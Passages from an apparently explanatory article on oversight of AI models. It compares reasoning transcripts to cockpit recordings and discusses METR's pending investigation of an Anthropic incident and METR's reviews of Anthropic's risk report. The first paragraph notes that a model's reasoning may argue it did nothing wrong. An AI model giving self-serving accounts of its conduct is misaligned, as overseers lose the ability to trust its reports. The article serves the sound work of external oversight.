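Unlike an altitude reading, a model's reasoning often includes an argument that the model did nothing wrong. A cockpit voice recording is more like a transcript, since pilots also explain themselves and can be wrong. But a rule that copied aviation and preserved only the transcript would leave inspectors unable to resample the model, an option crash investigators never have with a pilot.

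### METR's investigation

METR does not appear to have published the findings of its investigation at Anthropic by early December 2026, so it is not yet clear where METR agrees or disagrees with Anthropic's second explanation. If the agreed eight weeks began with the announcement on September 9, they ended on November 4, unless the two sides extended them.

Two METR reviews published since then cover other matters. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) relied only on Anthropic's internal risk report from August for their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, which they described as relatively lightweight. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) is about the risks of using AI to speed up AI research.

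METR's investigation could test the weakest parts of Anthropic's account. Anthropic has made only a preliminary assessment of the January incident, which METR could study in depth. METR could also repeat some of the grading with another developer's model, or have people read a larger sample. To repeat the resampling, METR would have to run Mythos 5, but Anthropic's September description of the agreement mentions only access to transcripts and employees.
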